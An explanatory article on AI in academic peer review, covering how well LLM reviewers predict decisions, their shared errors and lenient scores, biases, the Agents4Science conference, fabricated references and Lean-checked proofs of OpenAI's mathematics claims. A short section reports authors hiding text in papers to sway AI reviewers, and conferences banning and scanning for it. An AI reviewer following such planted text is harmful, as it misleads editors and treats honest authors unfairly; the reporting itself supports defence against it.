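ICLR accepted only 27.4% of papers. Adjusting for this raises the rejection rate to about 96% in the lowest score range and 37% in the highest, so a low score predicts rejection more reliably than a high score predicts acceptance.

Georgantas proposes using low scores only to pick out papers for a second look, with a person making the decision. Automatic rejection would be much riskier, because the lowest score range contains about 4% of the accepted papers in the sample. At a conference the size of ICLR 2026, which reviewed 19,490 papers, automatically rejecting that range would exclude more than 200 papers that reviewers would have accepted.

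Most of AIPR's predictive power seems to come from the LLM it runs on. On 100 of the papers, Georgantas compared the full tool with a one-paragraph request for a score, using GPT-5.4 for both. The full tool reached an AUROC of 0.87 and the simple request 0.80, a difference that could be due to chance. The full tool's scores were much steadier, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.7 points, compared with 2.8 for the simple request. Steadiness matters because more than half of the papers in the main test scored between 64 and 71, where a few points can separate a likely acceptance from a likely rejection.

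Baumann and colleagues compared human and AI-generated reviews submitted to ICLR 2026. On 8,015 papers that had both kinds, average human scores predicted decisions with an AUC (the same measure) of 0.822, and average AI scores with an AUC of 0.710. But area chairs saw all these scores before making their recommendations, so the comparison partly reflects which reviews they trusted. The AI reviews also came from whatever tools and prompts individual reviewers used. AIPR's scores had no influence on the decisions, which makes its result more impressive, but a third of the accepted papers in its sample were orals, the conference's top category, which are probably easier to tell apart from rejected papers.

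AI scores may be less useful for choosing the best papers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared reviews by three LLMs with human reviews of 300 ICLR 2026 papers. All three LLMs rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but used a narrower part of the scale than people did. The OpenAI and Anthropic models rated rejected papers and ordinary acceptances similarly to human reviewers, but gave comparatively low ratings to papers accepted for oral presentation. The LLMs also complained more often about missing comparisons with other methods, while people paid more attention to computing costs.

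An LLM could also predict decisions by remembering them from its training data. Georgantas therefore used an LLM whose training data ended in August 2025, five months before ICLR released its decisions, and *Style over Substance?* (2026) used only LLMs with a cutoff before 2026. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) instead tests for this by asking each LLM, in a fresh session without web access, whether it recognises a paper's title and knows whether the paper was accepted anywhere.

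Agreement with acceptance decisions is a poor measure of a review's quality. These decisions depend so much on the choice of committee that even a perfect judge of research would often disagree with them. An LLM could also predict them well by learning reviewers' preferences and mistakes. Counting the valid criticisms in a review is a better test for anyone who wants to know whether a paper is correct.

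### Whether a reviewer has to be a peer

Some objections to AI reviewers would remain even if the reviewers found every error. Akhil Bhardwaj of the University of Bath School of Management argues in Times Higher Education that peer review is a conversation within a scientific community. He says a peer knows the field's disputes and fashions and can see what an author is trying to do. He adds that a peer cares whether a finding is true and can be embarrassed by a bad judgement, while an LLM has nothing at stake.

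Bhardwaj adds that a human reviewer can be questioned and persuaded. Authors may put less effort into answering an LLM, and review would then improve papers less. Responsibility is also a problem, because if an AI review leads to a bad rejection, the editor, the publisher and the company that supplied the LLM can each blame someone else.

A reviewer doesn't have to be a peer in this sense to find errors. If a reviewer points out that an equation has the wrong sign, the author can check it whether or not the reviewer cares about the field. Turner recounts that Paul Bloom, who edits *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, gave Claude a paper he had already submitted to a journal. Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies, and Bloom wished he had consulted it before submitting. Erz, who criticises King and Worthington's conclusions, also uses LLMs to find remaining problems before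 showing a paper to colleagues.

No calculation can settle whether a paper matters. Turner accepts that AI may now be better at helping authors improve their papers, but thinks an accountable person should decide what a field ought to read. Musgrave worries about who would set the standards otherwise. A journal's reviewing prompt could fix in place whatever views were dominant when someone wrote it. King also asked, in his interview with Times Higher Education, whether OpenAI and Anthropic should decide what counts as good science.

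Bhardwaj's description fits the best human reviews better than typical ones. Reviewers are usually anonymous, so only the editor can hold them responsible, and they don't always engage seriously with authors' replies. Bloom argues that AI reviews should be compared with those of the median reviewer, who is tired, overworked and unpaid. But if a peer's judgement makes review valuable, the poor quality of many human reviews is also a reason to train and reward reviewers better, as Bhardwaj recommends.

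King and Worthington's main policy proposal would keep a person responsible without routinely using human reviewers. The author would run the journal's official prompt, then submit the paper with the resulting AI review and a reply to any criticisms they reject. The editor would read all three, could run a second AI review with a private prompt, and would consult human reviewers only when necessary.

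Under this system the author would have to persuade the editor instead of the reviewer, and the editor would be accountable for the decision. But the editor would also have to rule on the author's technical objections to the LLM's review, often outside their specialty, and recognise which ones need an expert. Editors with workloads like those at *Organization Science* might have little time for this.

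## Shared errors, lenient scores and manipulation in AI reviewing

An LLM that writes better reviews than most people can still make a journal's decisions worse if it replaces several reviewers at once. Journals ask for two or three reviews because one reviewer may notice what another overlooks, which only works if they overlook different things.

### Why reviewers need to make different mistakes

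Suppose each reviewer has a 36% chance of missing a flaw, the rate at which AAAI's AI system missed inserted errors. Three reviewers whose misses are independent will all miss it with probability 0.36³, or about 5%. If the reviewers are three copies of one LLM that always miss the same flaws, the probability stays at 36%.

Most panels fall somewhere in between. Let *c* be the share of cases in which the three reviewers succeed or fail together, as if they were one person. In the remaining cases they act independently. The chance that all three miss the flaw is then:

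*c* · *m* + (1 − *c*) · *m*³

| *c* | Chance that all three miss the flaw |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5% |
| 0.4 | 17% |
| 0.5 (half shared) | 20% |
| 1 (identical) | 36% |

A panel of better reviewers can still miss more flaws if its members make the same mistakes. Three identical reviewers who each miss 15% of flaws will also miss 15% together, whereas three independent reviewers who each miss 36% will miss only about 5% together.

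### How much AI reviewers have in common

The best data for estimating *c* come from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), in which 45 scientists judged 2,960 separate criticisms in human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. On average, one AI reviewer raised 36.3% of the human reviewers' criticisms that the scientists considered correct, significant and well supported. The three together raised 59.2%.

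If their misses had been independent, three such reviewers would have raised about 74%. Solving the formula for *c* gives about 0.4, although the three LLMs came from different companies. This estimate is rough, since the uncertainty in the 59.2% alone allows values from about 0.1 to 0.6. Some criticisms are also hard for anyone to think of, so *c* would be above zero for a panel of people too.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues also compared pairs of criticisms from two different reviewers of the same paper. Both criticisms made the same point in 20.9% of pairs from AI reviewers and 3.4% of pairs from human reviewers. Part of this sixfold gap arises because the AI reviews contained fewer criticisms. AI reviewers were limited to five and averaged 4.2, while human reviewers averaged 8.8, so two AI reviews form about 18 pairs and two human reviews about 77. That gives roughly 3.7 matching pairs between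 two AI reviews and 2.6 between two human reviews. Relative to the number of criticisms in each review, AI reviewers still repeated one another about three times as much as human reviewers did.

A single AI reviewer on a human panel doesn't have this drawback. AI and human criticisms matched in only 5.1% of pairs, and about a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had raised. The scientists judged 82% of these to be correct. These results support adding one AI review to several human ones, but are a reason not to replace the whole panel with AI.

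Repeated criticisms can mislead editors when they are wrong. The scientists' most common complaint was that the AI reviewers didn't know what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The expert who assessed this criticism explained that researchers at CERN, the European physics laboratory, keep such material internally and that nobody expects them to release it. An editor who saw the same demand in three AI reviews might think three experts had confirmed it.

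AI reviewers also reuse questions from paper to paper. When Baumann and colleagues generated reviews of 60 ICLR papers, the phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of them. The most common phrases in human reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1% of papers. All the AI reviews in this test came from one tool using one prompt, which probably made them more alike than reviews from many people's chatbots would be.

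Tests outside peer review show why adding more LLMs helps so little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine LLMs from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *φ* between their errors, they carry as much information as this number of independent judges:

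*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) · *φ*)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. On three sets of questions, the LLM panel was worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges, compared with 4.0 to 5.8 for people. People often disagree on these questions, so some of the LLMs' "errors" may be defensible minority views.

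Using different models reduces shared errors somewhat. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two LLMs that differed only in the random starting point of their training, and an average of 0.24 between different models. Its panel of ten judges was still equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones.

An editor can't account for shared errors without knowing that the reviews came from the same source. Giovanni Tripepi, an epidemiologist at Italy's National Research Council, and his colleague Maria Fusaro, a kidney specialist, submitted a paper to an international journal and received two identical reviews. According to the Italian news site TecnoAndroid, Tripepi concluded that both reviewers had used the same AI system and complained that the reviews weren't independent. The editor agreed to disregard both reviews and find new reviewers. Tripepi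 took this as an admission that an AI had written them, though one person could also have submitted the same text twice.

Two LLM reviews that make the same points in different words are harder to spot than identical ones, and would probably pass as independent agreement. Pangram labelled 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews AI-generated. If those reviews were spread at random, about one in five papers with four reviews would have received at least two of them.

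### Whether AI reviewers are too lenient

Reviewers can share a tendency to score generously, as well as a blind spot. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), a study of ICLR 2024, provides early evidence that this affects decisions. The study used the detector GPTZero on all 28,028 reviews of 7,404 submissions. After subtracting the false-positive rate on reviews from before ChatGPT, it estimated that at least 15.8% of the reviews were written with AI help.

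To compare scores fairly, the study looked at reviews of the same paper. Among 3,357 papers with at least one AI-assisted review and two human ones, scores in the AI-assisted reviews were 0.14 points higher on a ten-point scale. When an AI-assisted and a human review gave different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time.

To compare acceptance rates, they matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a similar paper that had only human reviews. The two papers' scores had to be identical except for the AI-assisted review's score and one human score in the matched paper. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and one AI-assisted review could be matched with a paper that had human scores of 5, 6 and anything else. The acceptance rate was 3.1 percentage points higher for papers with an AI-assisted review. The difference was 4.9 points for borderline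 papers, whose shared scores averaged between 5 and 6.

Reviewers chose whether to use an LLM, so those who did may have been more generous scorers anyway. The randomised experiment at ICML 2026 found almost no effect on scores or acceptance. The two results don't contradict each other, because neither of the experiment's policies let an LLM judge the paper.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analyzed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. For ICLR papers, the study used one human review as a measure of quality and compared the scores from the other reviews. AI-assisted reviews gave the weakest papers about 0.4 to 0.5 points more than human reviews did, but the gap disappeared for better papers. When GPT-4o reviewed papers on its own, it gave almost all of them a 6 or a 7, regardless of quality.

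This narrow range does more harm than generosity alone. If an LLM scored every paper two points too high, organisers could subtract two points. They can't recover differences that the scores don't contain. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found both problems in reviews of ICLR 2026 papers:

| Reviewer | Average score | Average gap between accepted and rejected papers |
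|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.3 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 0.87 |
| Llama | 7.9 | almost none |
| Qwen | 7.9 | almost none |

Verma describes a similar result from a study in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 language-processing conference that had accepted fewer than 25% of its submissions. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and o3-mini recommended accepting nearly all of the papers, while the stronger o3 and GPT-5 recommended accepting about two-thirds. The researchers hadn't given the models a target acceptance rate, so the models had to guess how selective the conference was.

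Leniency varies between LLMs. Of the three tested in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, only Gemini was generally generous. The AI-generated reviews that people submit also have less inflated scores than those in most of these tests. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports an average score of 4.43 for AI-generated reviews at ICLR 2026 and 4.13 for human ones, a difference of about 7%. Reviewers may lower an LLM's score before submitting it, or choose the score themselves and have the LLM write the text.

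An LLM's leniency also depends on its task. Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 ICLR 2025 papers and asked it to decide which to accept, as an area chair would. It accepted 44 papers, while the conference had accepted 107. The same LLM was too lenient as a reviewer and too strict as an area chair, so organisers have to test a model separately in each role.

### Whether LLMs favour AI-written papers or famous authors

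If LLMs preferred text by other LLMs, authors who wrote without AI would be at a disadvantage. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM-REVal* by simulating a conference. They took 100 human-written ICLR papers and had an AI system write papers on the same topics. In direct comparisons, the AI reviewers scored the AI-written paper higher in 66% of cases and the human-written paper higher in 26%. Human judges didn't share this preference.

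However, the AI system hadn't run any experiments. To save time, Li and colleagues had it predict the results and write them up. The AI reviewers may have responded favorably to the style, as Li and colleagues argue, or to invented results that were tidier than real ones. Either explanation is a problem for anyone relying on these reviewers to judge evidence. The main simulation also used DeepSeek models for both writing and reviewing, though Li and colleagues ran further review tests with other companies' models.

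The data from real conferences look less alarming. Sharma and colleagues first found that AI-assisted reviews raised the scores of human-written papers by 0.25 points and those of AI-assisted papers by 0.63. But AI-assisted papers were more common among weak submissions, and AI-assisted reviews are lenient towards all weak papers. When Sharma and colleagues compared AI-assisted and human reviews of the same papers, the extra increase for AI-assisted papers fell from 0.38 points to about 0.10, which could be due to chance. The difference wasn't significant at any level of paper quality either, but the highest-quality group contained only 29 AI-assisted papers, so the analysis could have missed a modest preference.

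The rewriting experiment by Baumann and colleagues tests style more directly because it compared two versions of the same paper. The LLM's version tended to score higher. Together, these results suggest that AI reviewers reward a certain way of writing, but there is little evidence that they favour AI-assisted papers as such at real conferences.

Authors' reputations can affect AI reviewers too. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, repeatedly gave GPT-4o-mini ten papers from the journal *PNAS*, changing only the author's name and university. They used two famous universities, Harvard and Stanford, and two little-known ones in the same states. The model recommended rejection about a quarter less often (1.7 percentage points) when an author was named than when the paper was anonymous. Papers attributed to the little-known universities received lower quality scores in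 every field, but the effect on rejections was smaller and less certain.

GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and ten papers are a narrow sample. But removing authors' names may not solve the problem. The model could identify who wrote six of the ten papers without seeing the names, apparently because its training data included earlier versions or news coverage. Howell and colleagues had to alter the titles and abstracts to stop it from recognising the papers.

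Human reviewers have the same bias. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at a leading economics journal in which hiding authors' identities lowered the acceptance rate for people at top institutions. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) notes that the size of this effect in human review varies between fields and methods.

### A conference with AI authors and AI reviewers

In October 2025, researchers mainly from Stanford University held Agents4Science, an online conference at which AI systems were both the lead authors and the reviewers. People could be co-authors but had to declare how much of the work the AI had done. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes what the organisers learned.

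The conference received 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored every complete paper from 1 to 6, using instructions that the organisers had adjusted to bring AI scores in line with human scores on earlier ICLR papers. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 went to human experts, who didn't see the AI reviews. The organisers then accepted 48.

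| AI reviewer | Average score, all papers | Average distance from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

All three AI reviewers had the same instructions, so the differences come from the models. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that its authors hadn't finished the experiments or had reported only the good results. But all three AI reviewers noticed that one paper's abstract didn't match its contents, and one found a number in the text that contradicted a table.

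The AI authors also had faults. An automated check found that only 111 papers (44%) had no suspect references. Papers on which AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. This suggests that human involvement improved the papers, although people may also have put more effort into their more promising projects.

The human experts saw only papers that the AI reviewers had approved, so the conference's results don't show how many good papers the AI reviewers rejected. The conference could have estimated this number by sending the experts a random sample of the other 174 papers. A journal that uses AI to screen submissions would need the same check, since its editors would otherwise never learn about mistaken rejections.

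### Attempts to influence AI reviewers

Some authors have tried to influence AI reviewers through the text of their papers, and tests by Baumann and colleagues, among others, have found the tools susceptible. ICML 2026 forbade such attempts and threatened to desk-reject papers that contained them. Agents4Science scanned every submission for such attempts, found them in two, and accepted neither paper.

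Organisers also have to decide how much to reveal about their systems. AAAI kept its exact instructions secret so that authors couldn't tailor papers to them. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to publish their instructions and model versions so that outsiders can look for biases. Both concerns are reasonable, and a conference could address them by giving independent testers confidential access. King and Worthington propose another compromise, a public prompt backed by a private one.

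### Whether to wait for better evaluation

Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems shouldn't write reviews. In their view, an automated reviewer must at least preserve the variety of human opinion and resist manipulation, and current systems do neither. Meeting both conditions wouldn't be enough, because a research community would also have to decide who is accountable for mistakes and how much human oversight to give up. They want conferences to test any such tool against manipulation and show that it raises few false alarms before deploying it. They cite reports of error-checking tools with false-positive rates as high as 35%.

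One objection is that human review has never had to meet this standard. Journals adopted peer review without trials, and few measure how many errors their reviewers miss. NeurIPS, unusually, tested its own reviewing and found that a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Refusing AI reviews until they pass a strict test could mean relying on worse human reviews.

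Baumann and colleagues answer that human errors are spread across many people and partly cancel out, while one LLM's errors affect every paper it reviews. This argument is persuasive for individual lapses and odd tastes but much weaker for biases that most reviewers share, since three reviewers who are all impressed by a Harvard affiliation don't correct one another. Human panels also have a *c* above zero, and the available evidence suggests only that theirs is lower.

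Centralisation also makes an AI reviewer easier to examine. Howell and colleagues collected 402,500 responses from one model to measure its bias, which would be impossible with human reviewers. If an audit finds a fault, the organisers may be able to correct it for every paper at once. Without an audit, the fault would affect all of those papers, so testing before deployment matters more for an AI reviewer than for any one person.

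The most useful test would compare whole panels of reviewers. Organisers could take papers with known errors and give each one to a panel of three people, a panel of two people and an LLM, and a panel of three different LLMs. They would then count the errors that every member of a panel missed and the false criticisms that several members shared. Comparing one AI review with one human review can't provide either number.

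## Checking references, proofs and experiments produced with AI

Software can settle some questions about a paper without a reviewer's judgement. It can usually determine whether a cited work exists. It can also confirm every step of a formal proof, though a person still has to check that it proves the right statement. It can rerun an experiment's code and compare the numbers, but matching numbers don't show that the experiment answered the question. AI companies' figures about their own internal research are the hardest to check, because outsiders have nothing to rerun.

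### Looking up a reference

An LLM asked for sources may cite a paper that doesn't exist, with real researchers' names and a plausible title. A team at Columbia University tested 26 LLMs and found that they invented 55% of the medical references the team requested, according to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026), which reprints the university's press release.

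Many references carry a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that a publisher registers for each paper. Software can look up the code and compare the title on record with the title in the reference. Suppose a reference cites a paper on detecting sepsis, but the DOI it gives belongs to an article on soil chemistry. An LLM may have invented the reference, or an author may have copied the wrong code for a real paper. The software should therefore search other databases for the cited title as well, and flag the reference as fabricated only if none of them lists it.

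The Columbia team, led by Maxim Topaz, used a rule of this kind in an audit of biomedical papers that *The Lancet* published in May 2026. According to dpa-AFX's *Study Finds Sharp Rise In Fake References In Medical Research Papers* (2026), the system searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It labelled a reference fake if it couldn't find the work anywhere, and faulty if the work existed but the details were wrong. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) adds that the team used AI to distinguish fabricated references from harmless differences, such as abbreviated titles. The system was 91% accurate.

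A lookup can't show whether a cited work supports the sentence that cites it. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* describes a fake-news detection paper that *Scientific Reports* retracted partly because many of its references were irrelevant or incorrectly cited. Someone has to read the cited works to find such faults, or at least check an LLM's assessment of them.

### How common fabricated references are

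The Columbia team's next large audit, published in *PNAS* in October 2026, covered 500,000 papers in chemistry, physics, materials science, engineering and computer science. The software checked 21.6 million references and classified 1,135 of them, in 619 papers, as fabricated. According to TecnoAndroid, it had searched for these references in seven bibliographic and web sources without finding them. The table shows how many papers in each audit had at least one fabricated reference.

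| Papers published in | Biomedicine | Science, engineering and computing |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 1 in 650 |
| Early 2026 | 1 in 277 | 1 in 435 |

The rate of fabricated references rose about tenfold in biomedicine and nearly fourfold in the other fields. Over the whole period, physics had the highest rate in the *PNAS* study (25.6 per 10,000 papers) and chemistry the lowest (4.3). More than a third of all the fabricated references were in just 27 papers.

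Two experts examined a random 400 of the flagged references and confirmed 85.8% as fabricated. At that rate, about 160 of the 1,135 flags were false alarms. That is only one for every 134,000 references checked, but fabricated references are so rare that these few errors still make up a noticeable share of the flags. If the tool had the same false-alarm rate on ICML's 24,661 submissions, with 43 references each as in the *PNAS* sample, it would wrongly flag about eight references, which organisers could easily check by hand. ICLR's software raised many more false alarms in practice, perhaps because it also had to look up references without a DOI.

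The *PNAS* study checked only references with a DOI, so it probably missed many fabrications. GPTZero found a much higher rate at NeurIPS 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. It checked 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and found at least 100 fabricated citations spread across 51 of them, or about one paper in 95. One paper had 15, and another cited work by "John Doe and Jane Smith". At least three reviewers had assessed each of these papers.

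GPTZero sells a citation checker and used the count to promote it, so it had a reason to find many. But anyone can look up the examples it published, so this claim is easier to check than a score from its AI-text detector. The rate is more than nine times what the Columbia team found in computer science. Part of the gap may exist because machine learning papers cite many preprints and conference papers without a DOI. GPTZero also counted some distorted versions of real references, which the *Lancet* audit's rule would treat as errors.

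AI is probably the main cause of the increase, since human error is unlikely to have grown nearly fourfold in three years. But Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) points out that the *PNAS* audit can't show that an LLM produced every missing reference. Authors also make mistakes, and the *Lancet* audit found signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent papers. Topaz told Fortune (2026) that he began the audits after an AI tool put a fabricated source into his own work.

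Peer review may remove some of these references. In another study by the Columbia team, 37.2 of every 10,000 preprints on the medical server medRxiv had a fabricated reference, compared with 16.4 of every 10,000 peer-reviewed articles. But the study didn't follow the same papers from preprint to publication, so the difference may partly reflect who posts preprints.

Journals are slow to act after a paper is published. At the time of the *PNAS* audit, they had retracted two of the 619 affected papers. Topaz thinks editors should treat a paper with one unverifiable reference differently from a paper with five or more. His team wants journals to check references automatically at submission.

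People still have to decide what a missing reference means. Retraction Watch reports that the editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* co-wrote an editorial with 31 references, at least nine of which did not exist or listed the wrong journal or authors. The publisher retracted it in November after the editors failed to explain the problems. But a Swedish national board dismissed a complaint about references in a book by Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, who said she had made ordinary editing mistakes.

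### What Lean checks

A formal proof can be checked much more thoroughly than a reference. Its author writes both the theorem and the argument in a language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the language's rules, a definition, an axiom or a theorem the kernel has already accepted. The check is the same whether a mathematician or an LLM wrote the proof, so nobody has to trust the author's competence.

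But Lean checks only the statement it receives. The twin prime conjecture claims that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Put differently, for every number *n* there is a larger prime *p* such that *p* + 2 is also prime. Someone might write this in Lean as follows and add a one-line proof:

```
theorem twin_primes : ∀ n : Nat, ∃ p, p > n → Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2) :=
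  fun n => ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)⟩
```

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ "there is", → "if … then" and ∧ "and". The second line sets *p* = 0 for every *n*. The proof then requires showing that if 0 is greater than *n*, both 0 and 2 are prime. But 0 is never greater than a natural number, so the condition is never met and the "if" statement is automatically true. Every step is valid, so Lean accepts the proof.

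The proof has nothing to do with prime numbers. The arrow in the first line should be ∧, so that *p* has to be both greater than *n* and prime. Lean can't detect this mistake because the statement as written is a valid theorem, although it isn't the twin prime conjecture.

A person therefore has to compare the formal statement with the claim in the paper. Here that means reading one line, but a theorem about fluids or quantum fields may depend on many definitions, and a mistake in any of them can make the statement easier to prove. Checking the statement and its definitions is still usually far less work than reading the proof.

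A Lean file can also leave a step unproved with the word "sorry", or assume the result by declaring it as an axiom. Software can list both, so a careful check will find them.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

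Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing OpenAI's repository, reports that about 42% of the main results in the company's AI-produced mathematics manuscripts have a Lean formalisation. If each family of manuscripts has one main result, about 156 results have a formal proof and 216 do not. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and warns that some of the unformalised results may contain errors.

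Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its first withdrawals within a day of the release. A sign error in one manuscript invalidated its argument and a construction that two others depended on, so OpenAI withdrew all three. It also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting statements. A wrong sign is the kind of mistake that stops the proof checker Lean from accepting a proof.

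Accounts differ on who found the problems. Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI discovered them in an internal audit. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722, but that figure can't be treated as an error rate because mathematicians had not had time to read most of the others.

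Outside checking has been patchy. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. He found only seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He expects the community to take time to accept the results. OpenAI consulted an independent panel of mathematicians, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, about how to release the work, but the group did not endorse the findings.

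Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. With the full list of about 4,000 problems, mathematicians could see which kinds the model handles well, which would help them decide how much to trust an unformalised proof.

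Formal proofs don't make a paper readable. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was kinder about the papers he looked at, which he thought cited other people's work better.

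Opinions of the whole release are just as divided. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, said it began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, according to *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* in The Indian Express. Alex Townsend of Cornell University said OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. This would have spared experts from searching for sign errors in the other manuscripts while OpenAI was still formalising them.

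Lean also can't check whether a result is new. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers said that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, when it had found existing papers that solved them, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results with formal proofs and said that nobody had made progress on the problems for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Even when a proof is correct, someone who knows the literature has to catch such omissions.

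### Formal proofs that don't match the paper

OpenAI's best-known claim shows why someone needs to read even a correct Lean proof. On 8 September 2026, the company published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving the problem. OpenAI's model took 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

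A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the Lean proof with the written paper and found that the two don't match. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

If Hansen is right, the mismatch probably doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, but the Lean proof can't verify a written argument it doesn't contain. Mathematicians who want to use the written method must therefore check it themselves. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, also allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, and neither version of the proof can settle the dispute.

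A later claim raised the question of whether the formal statement matched the famous problem. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense, and described this as part of another Clay problem. A committee of five physicists at first kept the 1,147-page proof private, saying they wanted to be convinced it was correct. They later released the Lean code with an assessment.

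In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the Columbia University physicist and blogger Peter Woit argues that the code proves a weak form of existence. Under the official description of the Clay problem, this form counts only if the proof also establishes further properties, which Woit says OpenAI hasn't done. Woit is a harsh critic who calls the announcement fraudulent, but anyone can compare his argument with the official text. If he is right, the Lean proof can be correct without solving the part of the problem that OpenAI's announcement implied it had solved.

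The committee released the manuscript about a month after the announcement. Woit writes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that its assessments of the Yang–Mills results mainly check whether the Lean code agrees with the claims in ordinary language. This comparison, which the twin prime example needed, doesn't show that the claims are the ones physicists care about.

In December, OpenAI published six papers, about 465 pages in all, claiming to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a long-standing problem about four-dimensional shapes. The accompanying Lean proof again takes a different route from the papers, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证*. The Lean proof covers only the central claim that the conjecture is false, and omits others, such as the claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples. This time OpenAI said so itself, so readers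 know which parts still need checking by hand. OpenAI also said that it hadn't run the Lean checks when it added the files to its repository, so readers have to run them before relying on the proof.

### Experiments by AI agents

Most fields have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. Software can rerun an analysis if researchers share their code and data, but the teams that had to do everything through ChatGPT in 2024 mostly failed to do this. A reproducible experiment can also be badly designed.

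In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 and gave each to an AI agent, an LLM that can use a computer and carry out a long task by itself. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as if they were reviewing for a leading conference.

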